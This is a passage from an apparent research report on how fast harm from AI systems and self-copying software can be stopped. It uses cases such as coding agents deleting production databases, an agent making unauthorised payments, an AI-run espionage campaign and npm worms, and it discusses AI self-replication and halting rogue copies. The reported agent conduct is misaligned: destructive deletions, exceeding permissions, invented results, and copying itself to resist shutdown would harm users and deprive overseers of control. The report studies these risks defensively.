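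### How uncertain the harmful share is

The estimate is a product, so a tenfold error in the harmful share causes a tenfold error in the estimated harm. In the Grok case, the 65 per cent figure comes from a sample of 20,000 images and is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, if the classifier is right. The figure for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

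The choice of what to count matters far more. Conger and colleagues put the share at 41 per cent or more, a deliberately conservative figure that counts only sexualised images of women. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, a period that began before the surge. TechSpot reports one researcher's figure of 85 per cent. The highest of these figures is about twice the lowest.

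None of these estimates measures consent, the lack of which made many of the images abusive. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the prompts or original photographs, so its 3 million include images that people requested of themselves and edits of pictures that were already sexual. The detection company Copyleaks did try to count nonconsensual images. Its conservative estimate for 31 December, as reported by Indicator, was roughly one a minute in the stream it observed. Differences in dates and coverage must explain part of the gap between 1 and 190 images a minute. Even so, a company estimating the harm from an hour's delay could have arrived at figures from 60 images to 11,400.

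Rare harms are harder to measure. If a company checks 20,000 random outputs and finds nothing harmful, the true share could still be as high as 1 in 6,700, at 95 per cent confidence. At a million calls a minute, that is up to 150 harmful outputs a minute, 15 times as many as in the worked example. If the share is 1 in 100,000, the company would have to check ten million outputs to find about 100 harmful ones.

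This uncertainty makes it harder to judge whether to cut off a service that a million other people are using properly, since a fault might be harming 10 people a minute or 150. It doesn't affect a comparison between two shutdown times for the same steady fault, because stopping it in 15 minutes rather than 30 halves the harm whatever the share.

### Brakes that work before anyone orders a stop

A developer can slow the spread of harm in advance with a rate limit, which sets how many calls an account can make per minute, and a per-account cap, which sets a total for a longer period. Suppose an abuser's program tries to send 5,000 harmful requests a minute. A rate limit of 60 a minute holds it to 60, and a cap of 1,000 a day then stops it for the day after about 17 minutes, even if nobody has noticed the abuse. Such a rate limit would not affect most customers. OpenRouter found a median gap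 between requests of 8.5 seconds for agent-like accounts (about seven requests a minute) and 47 seconds for human-like ones (just over one a minute).

The abuser can open more accounts, so the protection also depends on how hard it is to get one. Limiting a feature to paying users makes each account more expensive and removes many of the people who could misuse it. X imposed such a limit on 8 January, and Conger and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of images. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives figures of 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying ones, so a similar rule on ChatGPT would exclude about eleven users in twelve. Harmful calls might fall by less, because people who pay probably use the service more.

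Limits on individual accounts do little against a fault that affects ordinary users. In the worked example, the 10 harmful outputs a minute might go to 10 different people, each making only a few calls. Staged release, in which a developer gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else, works better here. If 1 per cent of traffic goes to the new version, the rate falls from 10 harmful outputs a minute to one every ten minutes.

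Limiting a release to a small share of traffic reduces harm mostly after the fault is detected. Suppose a user's complaint alerts the developer after 60 harmful outputs, and the developer then needs 30 minutes to stop the fault. With a full release, the complaint arrives after 6 minutes and another 300 harmful outputs follow, for a total of 360. With 1 per cent of traffic, the complaint takes 10 hours to arrive but only 3 more harmful outputs follow, for a total of 63.

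If the developer instead extends the release to everyone after two hours without complaints, the first stage produces 12 harmful outputs, the next five minutes or so produce another 48, and 300 more occur during the 30-minute response. The total is again 360, so staging the release has not reduced the number of harmful outputs. A developer can avoid this by making the first stage longer or by checking outputs itself instead of waiting for complaints.

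### Outputs that someone has to act on

Grok's replies on X did harm as soon as the account posted them, and other users could copy them before anyone removed the originals. Other outputs, such as bad medical advice or code with a security hole, do no harm until someone acts on them. The developer has more time to prevent this harm, but only if it can warn people as well as stop the model.

Suppose a faulty model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine to 10 people a minute, and each of them takes it two hours later. The developer stops the model after 30 minutes. By then 300 people have received the advice, but none has taken the dose, and a warning that reaches them all within the next 90 minutes could prevent all the harm. Without a warning, the shutdown protects only people who had not yet asked. To send the warning, the developer needs records of who received the faulty answers, and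 if the calls came through another company's product, it may have to rely on that company to pass the warning on.

This extra time disappears when a program carries out the output immediately. According to OpenRouter, agent-like accounts used a tool in 80 per cent of their requests in October, compared with 1 per cent for human-like accounts. If that rate held in November, when agent-like accounts made 21 per cent of requests, about one request in six came from an agent-like account using a tool. In such requests, there is often no person able to notice a mistake before it takes effect.

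## Harm done by agents acting on other systems

Agents work faster than people, and one customer can run hundreds of them in parallel. They also hold real permissions, so the systems they act on usually carry out their commands. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a database belonging to a customer of the hosting company Railway. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the company's servers had handled the command like any other with a valid key.

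Some actions cannot be undone, and agents are poor at limiting the damage from their mistakes. In Abdelwahab's experience, a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse by trying to fix it.

### Estimating the number of irreversible acts

The estimate for hosted models needs two changes to fit agents. It has to count actions instead of calls, and it has to separate the damage that someone can repair from the damage that nobody can:

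irreversible acts = agents × actions per minute × share that succeed × share that are irreversible × minutes.

An action "succeeds" here if it goes through and does damage, intended or not. OpenRouter's figures for agent-like accounts imply a realistic speed of about six actions a minute.

If a company runs 100 agents and each takes 6 actions a minute, together they take 600 actions a minute. If 1 in 100 of those actions is harmful, the agents take 6 harmful actions a minute, or 180 during a shutdown that takes half an hour. If 1 in 10 harmful actions is irreversible, that includes 18 irreversible ones.

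Both shares are invented, because public records count accidents but not the actions that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 344 verified cases in which agents harmed organisations between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of them with no outside attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many billions of harmless actions agents took.

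When a single irreversible act would be a disaster, the useful number is the chance that it happens before the shutdown. If such acts occur at random, at an average of λ per minute, the chance of at least one within T minutes is

P = 1 − e^(−λT).

With λ = 0.6, the chance is 45 per cent after one minute and 95 per cent after five. To keep the chance below 5 per cent, the company would have to stop all 100 agents within about five seconds of the fault appearing. With a single agent, it would have about eight and a half minutes. Doubling the number of agents running in parallel halves the time available for a shutdown.

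The formula assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model with the same faulty instruction will often make the same mistake together, so for a given average, accidents would be less frequent but more damaging. The formula also treats all acts as equally harmful. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* describes two unauthorised payments, each a single action. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on groceries when its user had only asked where eggs were cheapest. A year later a trading agent misread a request for a small transfer and sent a stranger its entire holdings, worth roughly $250,000, or about 8,000 times the grocery payment.

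### Deletions by coding agents

The best accounts of accidental damage come from companies whose coding agents deleted something important. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its production database (the live one that customers use) on 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's timeline. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a password problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume with a single command, which took nine seconds.

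Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway later recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware dates the recovery to about 27 April. Crane had believed that the only recent backups were on the deleted volume. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. For about three days, neither side could say with confidence whether the deletion was permanent.

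An AI agent deleted the live course platform DataTalks.Club while cleaning up a smaller mistake. The platform's owner, alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website on the evening of 26 February 2026 when he noticed that the agent was creating far too many resources. He cancelled the operation, but the agent had already created some of them. It began deleting the duplicates, then switched to a command that deletes everything in a given inventory. By then the inventory was an old one that listed the live platform. The owner saw the agent propose the command and let it run because it seemed logical.

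The owner found the platform down when he opened it at about 11 p.m., and the automatic backups were gone too. About 90 minutes later, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a copy that he couldn't see. AWS had restored it by about 10 p.m. the next day, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The owner blames himself for delegating the commands and for never fully testing his backups.

Work that exists only on one person's computer is harder to recover. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes how an engineer at the software company Mergify asked Claude Code to remove one old working copy of the company's code. He approved the agent's suggestion without much thought, and thirty seconds later all 29 of his active copies were gone, along with every change he had not yet committed to the project's history.

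Two other cases rest on weaker evidence. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's claim, made in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code erased 48,218 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a deletion that ran for four minutes even though the agent noticed the problem and tried to stop its own script. Recovery tools could list the lost files' names, but the drive had already wiped their contents.

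Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that an AWS customer system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and blames access controls that a person misconfigured. It says the fault affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Both explanations can be true, since an agent can only delete what its permissions allow. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

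### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

These deletions were complete before anyone knew about them. At the American brokerage Knight Capital, on 1 August 2012, senior staff could see the damage building and still took about 45 minutes to stop it. No AI was involved, but the case is the best-documented example of automated actions causing harm faster than the people in charge could stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

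| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs new code on its order-routing servers in stages. A technician misses one of the eight, which keeps an old, defective function. |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | An internal system starts sending e-mails that name the old function as an error. Staff receive 97 before the market opens and act on none. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server sends orders continuously, even after it has filled the customers' requests. Senior staff see large positions building up. |
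| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians search for the cause while the system stays connected to the market. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activates the old function there too. |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop. |

The servers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million on them, an average of about $10 million for each minute of delay. Trading presumably sped up after the failed repair, so the later minutes probably cost more.

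Knight had more trouble tracing the trades than detecting them. The e-mails could have warned Knight 89 minutes before the opening, but they were not designed as alarms and staff did not usually read them. Staff still saw the positions at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from, because the account that held them also collected trades from other sources and the monitoring screen lagged when volumes were high.

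Knight's technicians spent most of the delay looking for the cause. They could have stopped the losses before finding it by disconnecting the router from the market, but the SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so. Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted legitimate business, because it handled about 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. The technicians tried to repair the system while it was still running, which Abdelwahab warns that agents also do.

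An automatic rule could have blocked the orders much sooner. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. At the average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight knew how to build such a link, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits.

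### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Agents can also break into other organisations' systems, with or without a person directing them. OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone directing them to. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic considers the group Chinese state-sponsored. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

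At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several a second. At three a second, 5,000 requests take about 28 minutes. The campaign as a whole moved more slowly, partly because it waited for people to approve the important steps. According to a summary by Anthropic, there are perhaps four to six such steps in each hacking campaign. In one example, the AI took one to four hours to find and use a way in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. Extracting a database took two to six hours of the AI's time and five to twenty minutes of the operator's. A target that noticed the intruder early in either stage would have had hours to respond.

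Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. In the estimate for agents, these errors lower the share of actions that succeed but do not change the number of actions per minute.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the first harmful request or the time between identifying an account and closing it, so the shutdown latency is unknown. Ten days is enough time for 40 consecutive six-hour database extractions, though an account that Anthropic identified on the first day would have had far less time.

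Closing the accounts could not remove the attackers from systems they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. It notified the affected organisations, which had to find and remove the intruders themselves. Anthropic is the only source for most of these figures, and it has a commercial interest in them because it argues in the same document that defenders need models like Claude.

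### How quickly intruders reach a second machine

An intruder on one machine often has to reach others before doing serious damage. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security firm, calls the time between first access and movement to another system "breakout time". For criminal intrusions in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

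CrowdStrike sells software that detects and stops intrusions, so it benefits when customers believe they have very little time. Its average also comes only from intrusions it observed and includes attackers who used no AI. But that average is one of the few measurements of w, the time an intruder needs before the step that does the harm. A company that takes an hour to isolate an infected machine will usually be too late to confine the intruder to it. One that takes ten minutes has a reasonable chance against an average intruder and none against the fastest. The average covers only the intruder's first move, so it isn't a doubling time.

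More recent cases point to shorter times. In August 2026 CrowdStrike described a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. In another campaign, attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. That is hundreds of times the rate in the 2025 espionage campaign, though a request to a model is not necessarily an action against a victim.

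### Which harms accumulate and which finish in one step

Whether harm accumulates depends partly on how quickly someone can respond. The table shows how much damage a shutdown would have prevented in five of these cases if it had taken effect ten seconds or ten minutes after the damage began, assuming the damage occurred at a steady pace.

| Case | Time to complete | Saved by a stop after 10 seconds | Saved by a stop after 10 minutes |
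|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent's $250,000 transfer | One action | Nothing | Nothing |
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mergify's 29 working copies | 30 seconds | About 19 copies | Nothing |
| Reddit user's 48,218 files | 103 seconds | About 43,500 files | Nothing |
| Knight Capital's trades | 45 minutes | Nearly all of the $460 million | About $360 million |

Payments and deletions of a whole database finish in one step. When an agent deletes many files one by one, the harm accumulates, but too fast for a person to interrupt, so only an automatic rule could stop it partway. Faulty trades accumulate for as long as the system stays connected. Intrusions spread from one target to the next, so closing an attacker's account protects organisations the attacker has not yet reached, but not data the attacker has already copied.

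An outage caused by an agent starts with a single step and continues to do harm after the agent has finished. DataTalks.Club was offline for about 24 hours, and PocketOS's customers worked with incomplete records for about three days. Switching off the agent sooner would not have shortened either disruption. Only a faster recovery could have, and in both cases recovery depended on backup copies that the affected organization could not see.

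The owner of a system can also change which kind of harm an agent can do. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours before making it final, a delay that its website already applied but its API did not. With that delay, Crane's ten-minute response would have been fast enough. A limit of 100 deletions a minute would have stretched the Reddit user's 103 seconds of deletions to about eight hours, long enough for someone to notice. Such limits are still uncommon. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop of any kind in about 80 per cent. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, cases involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one, while cases of informational and economic harm usually lacked the legal authority.

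## Model copies and self-copying programs

A developer's shutdown does not reach downstream copies of an open-weight model, because they run without the developer's servers. The developer can't repair those copies either. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

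In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the file, but it kept circulating. The leak matters little now, since Meta published the next version's weights itself and many developers routinely release theirs.

A developer may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, even one it never released. Training leaves copies on many separate chips, as well as versions saved partway through. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem for this reason.

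### How fast published models spread

Most people who download open-weight models get them from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. Its published download totals start on the seventh day after release, so first-day downloads have to be estimated from the first week's average.

| Model | Average day in first week | First week | First two weeks | First month |
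|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 117,000 | 822,000 | 2.1 million | 5.0 million |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61,000 | 429,000 | 788,000 | 2.7 million |
| GLM-5 | 52,000 | 362,000 | 759,000 | 4.4 million |
| DeepSeek OCR | 43,000 | 302,000 | 1.3 million | 4.3 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14,000 | 100,000 | 463,000 | 1.4 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,600 | 25,000 | 61,000 | 114,000 |

Five of the six had more downloads in their second week than in their first, so first-day downloads may have been below the average. GLM-5.3, a more recent release, fits the same range. It came out on 4 September 2026 and had 410,100 downloads when Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* listed its first weekly score.

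These figures count requests to Hugging Face's file servers. They don't measure how many separate people and organisations hold a working copy, which is the number a shutdown depends on. Automated testing systems inflate the count by fetching the same model repeatedly. The count also misses copies, because a company can download a model once and run it on a thousand servers, and some people get their models from other sites. Lambert and Brand give the example of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which rose from nothing to 27 per cent of open-model traffic on OpenRouter within about a month without a matching rise in downloads.

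Most downloads are of small models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, models with under a billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) account for 83 per cent of downloads where the size is known, and models with over 100 billion account for 1 per cent. The small models run on ordinary computers, while the large ones need expensive hardware.

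People also alter the models they download and publish the results, called derivatives. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. These figures cover the whole Qwen family, not a single release.

Each derivative of a model has its own page and owner, so it stays up when a platform removes the original. To remove the derivatives too, the platform would have to trace which models were derived from the original, sometimes through several rounds of alteration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads go to models at least two rounds of alteration away from the original.

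### Delisting after an hour, a day or three days

Suppose a new model gains N downloads an hour and the platform delists it, meaning that it removes the download page, after t hours. By then there have been Nt downloads. If a share s of them leaves a lasting copy in separate hands, the number of copies is

C = sNt.

GPT-OSS 120B averaged about 2,500 downloads an hour in its first week. The table uses that rate with two guesses for s.

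| Delisted after | Downloads | Copies if 1 download in 10 leaves one | Copies if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,500 | 250 | 2 or 3 |
| 24 hours | 60,000 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 72 hours | 180,000 | 18,000 | 180 |

The developer now asks everyone to delete the model, and each holder has a 99 per cent chance of complying. The chance that at least one of C copies survives is 1 − 0.99^C, which is 92 per cent for 250 copies. With 6,000 copies, about 60 survive on average, and the chance of deleting them all is practically zero. The recall has a good chance of succeeding only if the platform acts within the first hour and hardly anyone has kept the file.

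One surviving copy is enough to restart the spread, because its holder can upload it to another site, where it can gain downloads as quickly as before. Blocking most of the copying would not end the spread either. One uploaded file can supply thousands of people, which puts the partial-shutdown threshold, 1 − 1/R, close to 100 per cent.

The largest models take longer to download, which gives the platform a little extra time. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which takes 2 hours 13 minutes to download at a gigabit per second. If the platform delisted the model after an hour, someone with that connection would have less than half the file. A company with a connection ten times faster would have finished in 13 minutes.

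Delisting is still worth doing. GPT-OSS 120B had 2.7 million downloads in its first month, and removing it after 72 hours would have preceded about 93 per cent of them. Some of those users would have looked elsewhere, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Delisting therefore helps most against harms that grow with the number of users, and much less against a capable group that needs only one copy and is willing to search for it.

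### Shai-Hulud and its successors

A downloaded model stays where it is until a person copies it again, but Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, copies itself. It spreads through npm, the registry where programmers get ready-made packages of JavaScript code. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals the developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of the developer's packages. No AI model directs the worm, but it is a recent, measured case of self-copying software on a platform whose owner can remove the copies.

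KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, dates the first infected package to about 17:58 Universal Time on 14 September. Nine days later, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported a total of more than 500 infected packages. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* records that the infected packages were removed and that npm tightened its publishing rules, but it gives no times, so it doesn't show how long containment took.

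A second wave began on 21 November 2025 and was detected on 24 November, according to BeyondMachines' *Massive NPM supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages*. Estimates of its size range from 492 packages to 1,000. An early count in Phoenix Security's *Shai Hulud* listed 198 confirmed packages, 410 suspected ones and about 25,000 affected code repositories (online folders where developers keep their projects). Goldberg Security later put the number of packages at about 796. If the worm grew from one package to 796 in those three days, the number doubled every seven and a half hours on average. Most of the spread may have happened in a much shorter time.

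Later versions were faster. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a wave on 11 May 2026 that began with 84 infected releases in six minutes and reached 169 npm packages by the end of the day. On 19 May, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

The best timeline is for a descendant called ChainDrop, which struck on 4 August 2026. Likhith (2026) reconstructed the timeline in *ChainDrop npm Worm* for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks. Microsoft independently confirmed that the worm affected more than 400 packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that these packages together had about two billion installs a month.

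| Time (UTC) | Event | Packages infected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | The first infected package appears on npm | 1 |
| 10:18 | A user raises the first public alarm | About 12 |
| 10:39 | npm removes the first infected version | About 216 |
| 13:20 | Likhith's count ends | 444 |
| 18:10 | The 11 packages that started the outbreak are clean, but at least two others are still infected | Still rising |

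Detection took 43 minutes if measured to the public alarm, though StepSecurity's own monitoring had flagged releases within minutes. The decision and the first removal took another 21 minutes. Propagating the shutdown took the longest, more than seven and a half hours, because npm had to clean up hundreds of packages while the worm was publishing new ones.

The worm spread fastest in the 21 minutes after the alarm, when the number of infected packages rose from about 12 to about 216, doubling every five minutes. The next doubling took 2 hours 41 minutes. The worm spread in bursts because one stolen credential could give it access to every package that an organisation publishes. At 10:39 it infected two related groups of packages, 152 in all. Removals may have slowed the worm afterwards, or it may have run out of victims with that many packages.

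If npm had frozen all publishing when the alarm was raised, it would have spared about 97 per cent of the packages. But one complaint about one project would then have stopped every other developer from releasing anything. An automatic limit on how many packages an account can update in a few minutes would have disrupted far fewer people.

The worm's history also shows how a surviving copy can restart an outbreak. On 12 May 2026, someone published the source code of one version. The code was soon taken down, but Unit 42 traced a 1 June attack on 32 of Red Hat's packages to malware derived from it. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September, after a gap of 111 days, the security company Aikido found an already documented version of the worm in four new npm releases.

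Cleaning up npm did not help machines that had already installed ChainDrop. Unit 42 found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's pattern for dumping stolen data. Late on 4 August, the attackers moved their operation to a new server without having to update the worm. Within about 19 hours, Unit 42 saw traffic to the new server from victims on four continents.

A hasty shutdown could add to the damage from the version of the worm released on 11 May. The worm checked every minute whether a stolen credential still worked, and if the owner had revoked it, the worm deleted the owner's files. Responders had to remove the worm from the machine before revoking the credential.

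### AI systems that copy themselves

The evidence that an AI system could spread this way on its own is thin and somewhat out of date. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". They found only two studies of it, with conflicting results. Their rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and models have become much more capable since then.

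Other evaluations test whether an agent will copy itself without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests agents managing a computer service that comes under strain, for example from heavy traffic, with instructions that don't mention replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses a similar set-up and also checks whether the new copy works. In both cases the agent already has access to the machines it would need. If it copies itself, that shows it will do so under pressure, but not that it could obtain a server from a stranger or stay hidden on one. The operator could also find and delete every copy.

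A fully realistic test would require releasing a system to see whether anyone could stop it. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may make good evidence on the most dangerous abilities impossible to get, so the lack of a demonstration isn't very reassuring.

Barnett thinks removing such copies could be extraordinarily difficult. Future systems might acquire computing power, move their weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, but running it takes only a few, so each copy could fit in a small, inconspicuous installation. Barnett adds that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

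Model copies might spread more slowly than self-copying programs because they are larger and cost more to run. ChainDrop's main file is 727 kilobytes. A one-terabyte model is about 1.4 million times larger, and it can't run on most of the computers that a worm infects. If each copy needs 2 hours 13 minutes to send itself to the next server, one copy can become about 1,000 in a day. If a suitable server rents for $20 an hour, those 1,000 copies would cost $20,000 an hour to run, which they would have to earn or steal. If they used stolen servers instead, the owners might notice the heavy load.

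A self-copying program could avoid most of that overhead by calling a hosted model through an API instead of copying the model. It would then be small enough to spread like ChainDrop, but it would depend on the model's host, which could cut off its access.

For today's largest models, the cost argument seems stronger to the extent that capable hardware is scarce and monitored. It is weak for small models, and it will weaken for others as developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

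### Stopping copies that are already running

To stop a copy that is already running, authorities would have to find the hardware or get help from whoever controls it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests starting the search with the system's network address and possibly using tools that recognise AI-written text. Turning off copies in a few data centres is technically fairly simple, but tracking down every copy may be impossible if they are on personal computers or spread across a network of hijacked machines.

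Cloud hosts could block copies running on rented servers. A host that knows its customers can close the right account, so *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes that hosts strictly check customers' identities. It also proposes these checks for financial services and online job sites, to make it harder for a rogue system to earn money and rent more machines. These measures would not affect a copy on privately owned hardware or with a host that refuses to cooperate.

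Seizing the hardware ends whatever is running on it, but officials face the same problems of location and legal authority as when they try to cut its power. They also cannot tell from a seized machine whether its owner made a backup. Against a widely spread system, the remaining options would themselves do enormous damage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mentions cutting parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, but says even these might not work. Barnett notes that some data centres have shielding against such pulses.

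Much therefore depends on what governments do before a dangerous model exists. Barnett recommends that they track AI chips and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Barnett also recommends that governments prevent the most dangerous models from being trained, because restricting their use afterwards would require monitoring even small groups of chips.

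Barnett is also the lead author of *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, and both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so their agreement is not independent support. Some of their proposals could be carried out sooner than others. According to the earlier paper, no technical obstacle prevents tracking chip shipments or limiting the release of open models. It gives its lowest readiness rating to monitoring consumer computers, where copies of small models are hardest to reach.

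## What cloud outages show about finding and reversing a fault

Companies seldom publish how long they take to switch off an AI system, but they do publish reports on cloud outages, called postmortems, which usually include a timeline of how engineers found and reversed the fault. Reversing a fault involves much of the same work as shutting down an AI system, because someone has to notice the problem, work out which system is responsible and change it on every server. Engineers often use a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier version that worked.

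*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems handle cloud incidents, lists four standard stages: detection, triage (judging the severity and picking a team), diagnosis and mitigation. Triage and diagnosis usually fall within decision time, and mitigation covers execution and propagation.

The total length of an outage overstates how long a shutdown takes, because it includes the time spent restoring service, which a shutdown doesn't require. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, engineers corrected the original fault in under three hours, then spent nearly twelve more restoring the services that depended on it.

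The time it takes to detect a cloud outage is close to a best case for detecting AI harm. A failing service returns errors, which monitoring programs count, and customers complain within minutes. A model that recommends a dangerous dose returns an ordinary answer, so error counts don't reveal it.

### Eight outages from onset to recovery

The timings below come from the companies' own accounts, some quoted by others. For 2024 and 2025, the sources are CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* and a post by Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites. For Google's June 2025 outage, Willison (2025) quotes the company's report, BTW Media's *One policy every region* gives the stages of the response, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service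 issues* (2025) gives the end time. For 2026, Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* goes through reports by Google and GitHub, which hosts programmers' code.

| Outage | Onset | Detected | Cause found | Fix begins | Fix everywhere | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 04:09 UTC | Not published | Not published | 1 h 18 min | Not published | About 11 days (99%) |
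| OpenAI, 11 December 2024 | 15:16 PST | 3 min before onset | At onset | 11 min | 4 h 22 min | 4 h 22 min |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | About 10:45 PDT | Within 2 min | Within 10 min | About 25 min | About 40 min | About 7 h 30 min |
| AWS, 19 October 2025 | 23:48 PDT | "Immediately" | 50 min | 1 h 27 min | 2 h 52 min | 14 h 32 min |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 11:28 UTC | 3 min | 2 h 9 min | 1 h 37 min (partial) | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |
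| GitHub, 13 September 2026 | 07:33 UTC | At most 1 h 17 min | Not published | Not published | Not published | 3 h 11 min |
| GitHub, 23 September 2026 | 07:57 UTC | Not published | Not published | Not published | 3 h 1 min | 20 h 58 min |
| Google Cloud, London, 19 October 2026 | 07:00 BST | About 4 min | Not published | About 4 min (blocked) | 54 min | Not published |

Onset is the first failure that customers could see, except for CrowdStrike, Google's June outage and GitHub's first outage, where it is the start of the change or job that caused the trouble. "Fix begins" is the first corrective step, even if it only partly worked.

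Where a company gives a detection time, it is usually a few minutes. GitHub's 77 minutes is the exception, and customers may have noticed nothing for much of that time. A job that cleaned up old data was overloading a database. GitHub had an automatic safeguard to slow the job down, but it measured only how far the database's copies lagged behind the original. That lag stayed low while the original ran out of connections, so the safeguard did not prevent the overload.

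Diagnosis times differ far more. OpenAI's engineers knew the cause by the time customers noticed a problem. Cloudflare's engineers needed more than two hours, about 70 per cent of the time it took to restore traffic. Their system kept recovering and failing because a database produced a good configuration file on some runs and a bad one on others. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down as well. The engineers suspected an attack and tried measures such as limiting accounts, which didn't fix the faulty file.

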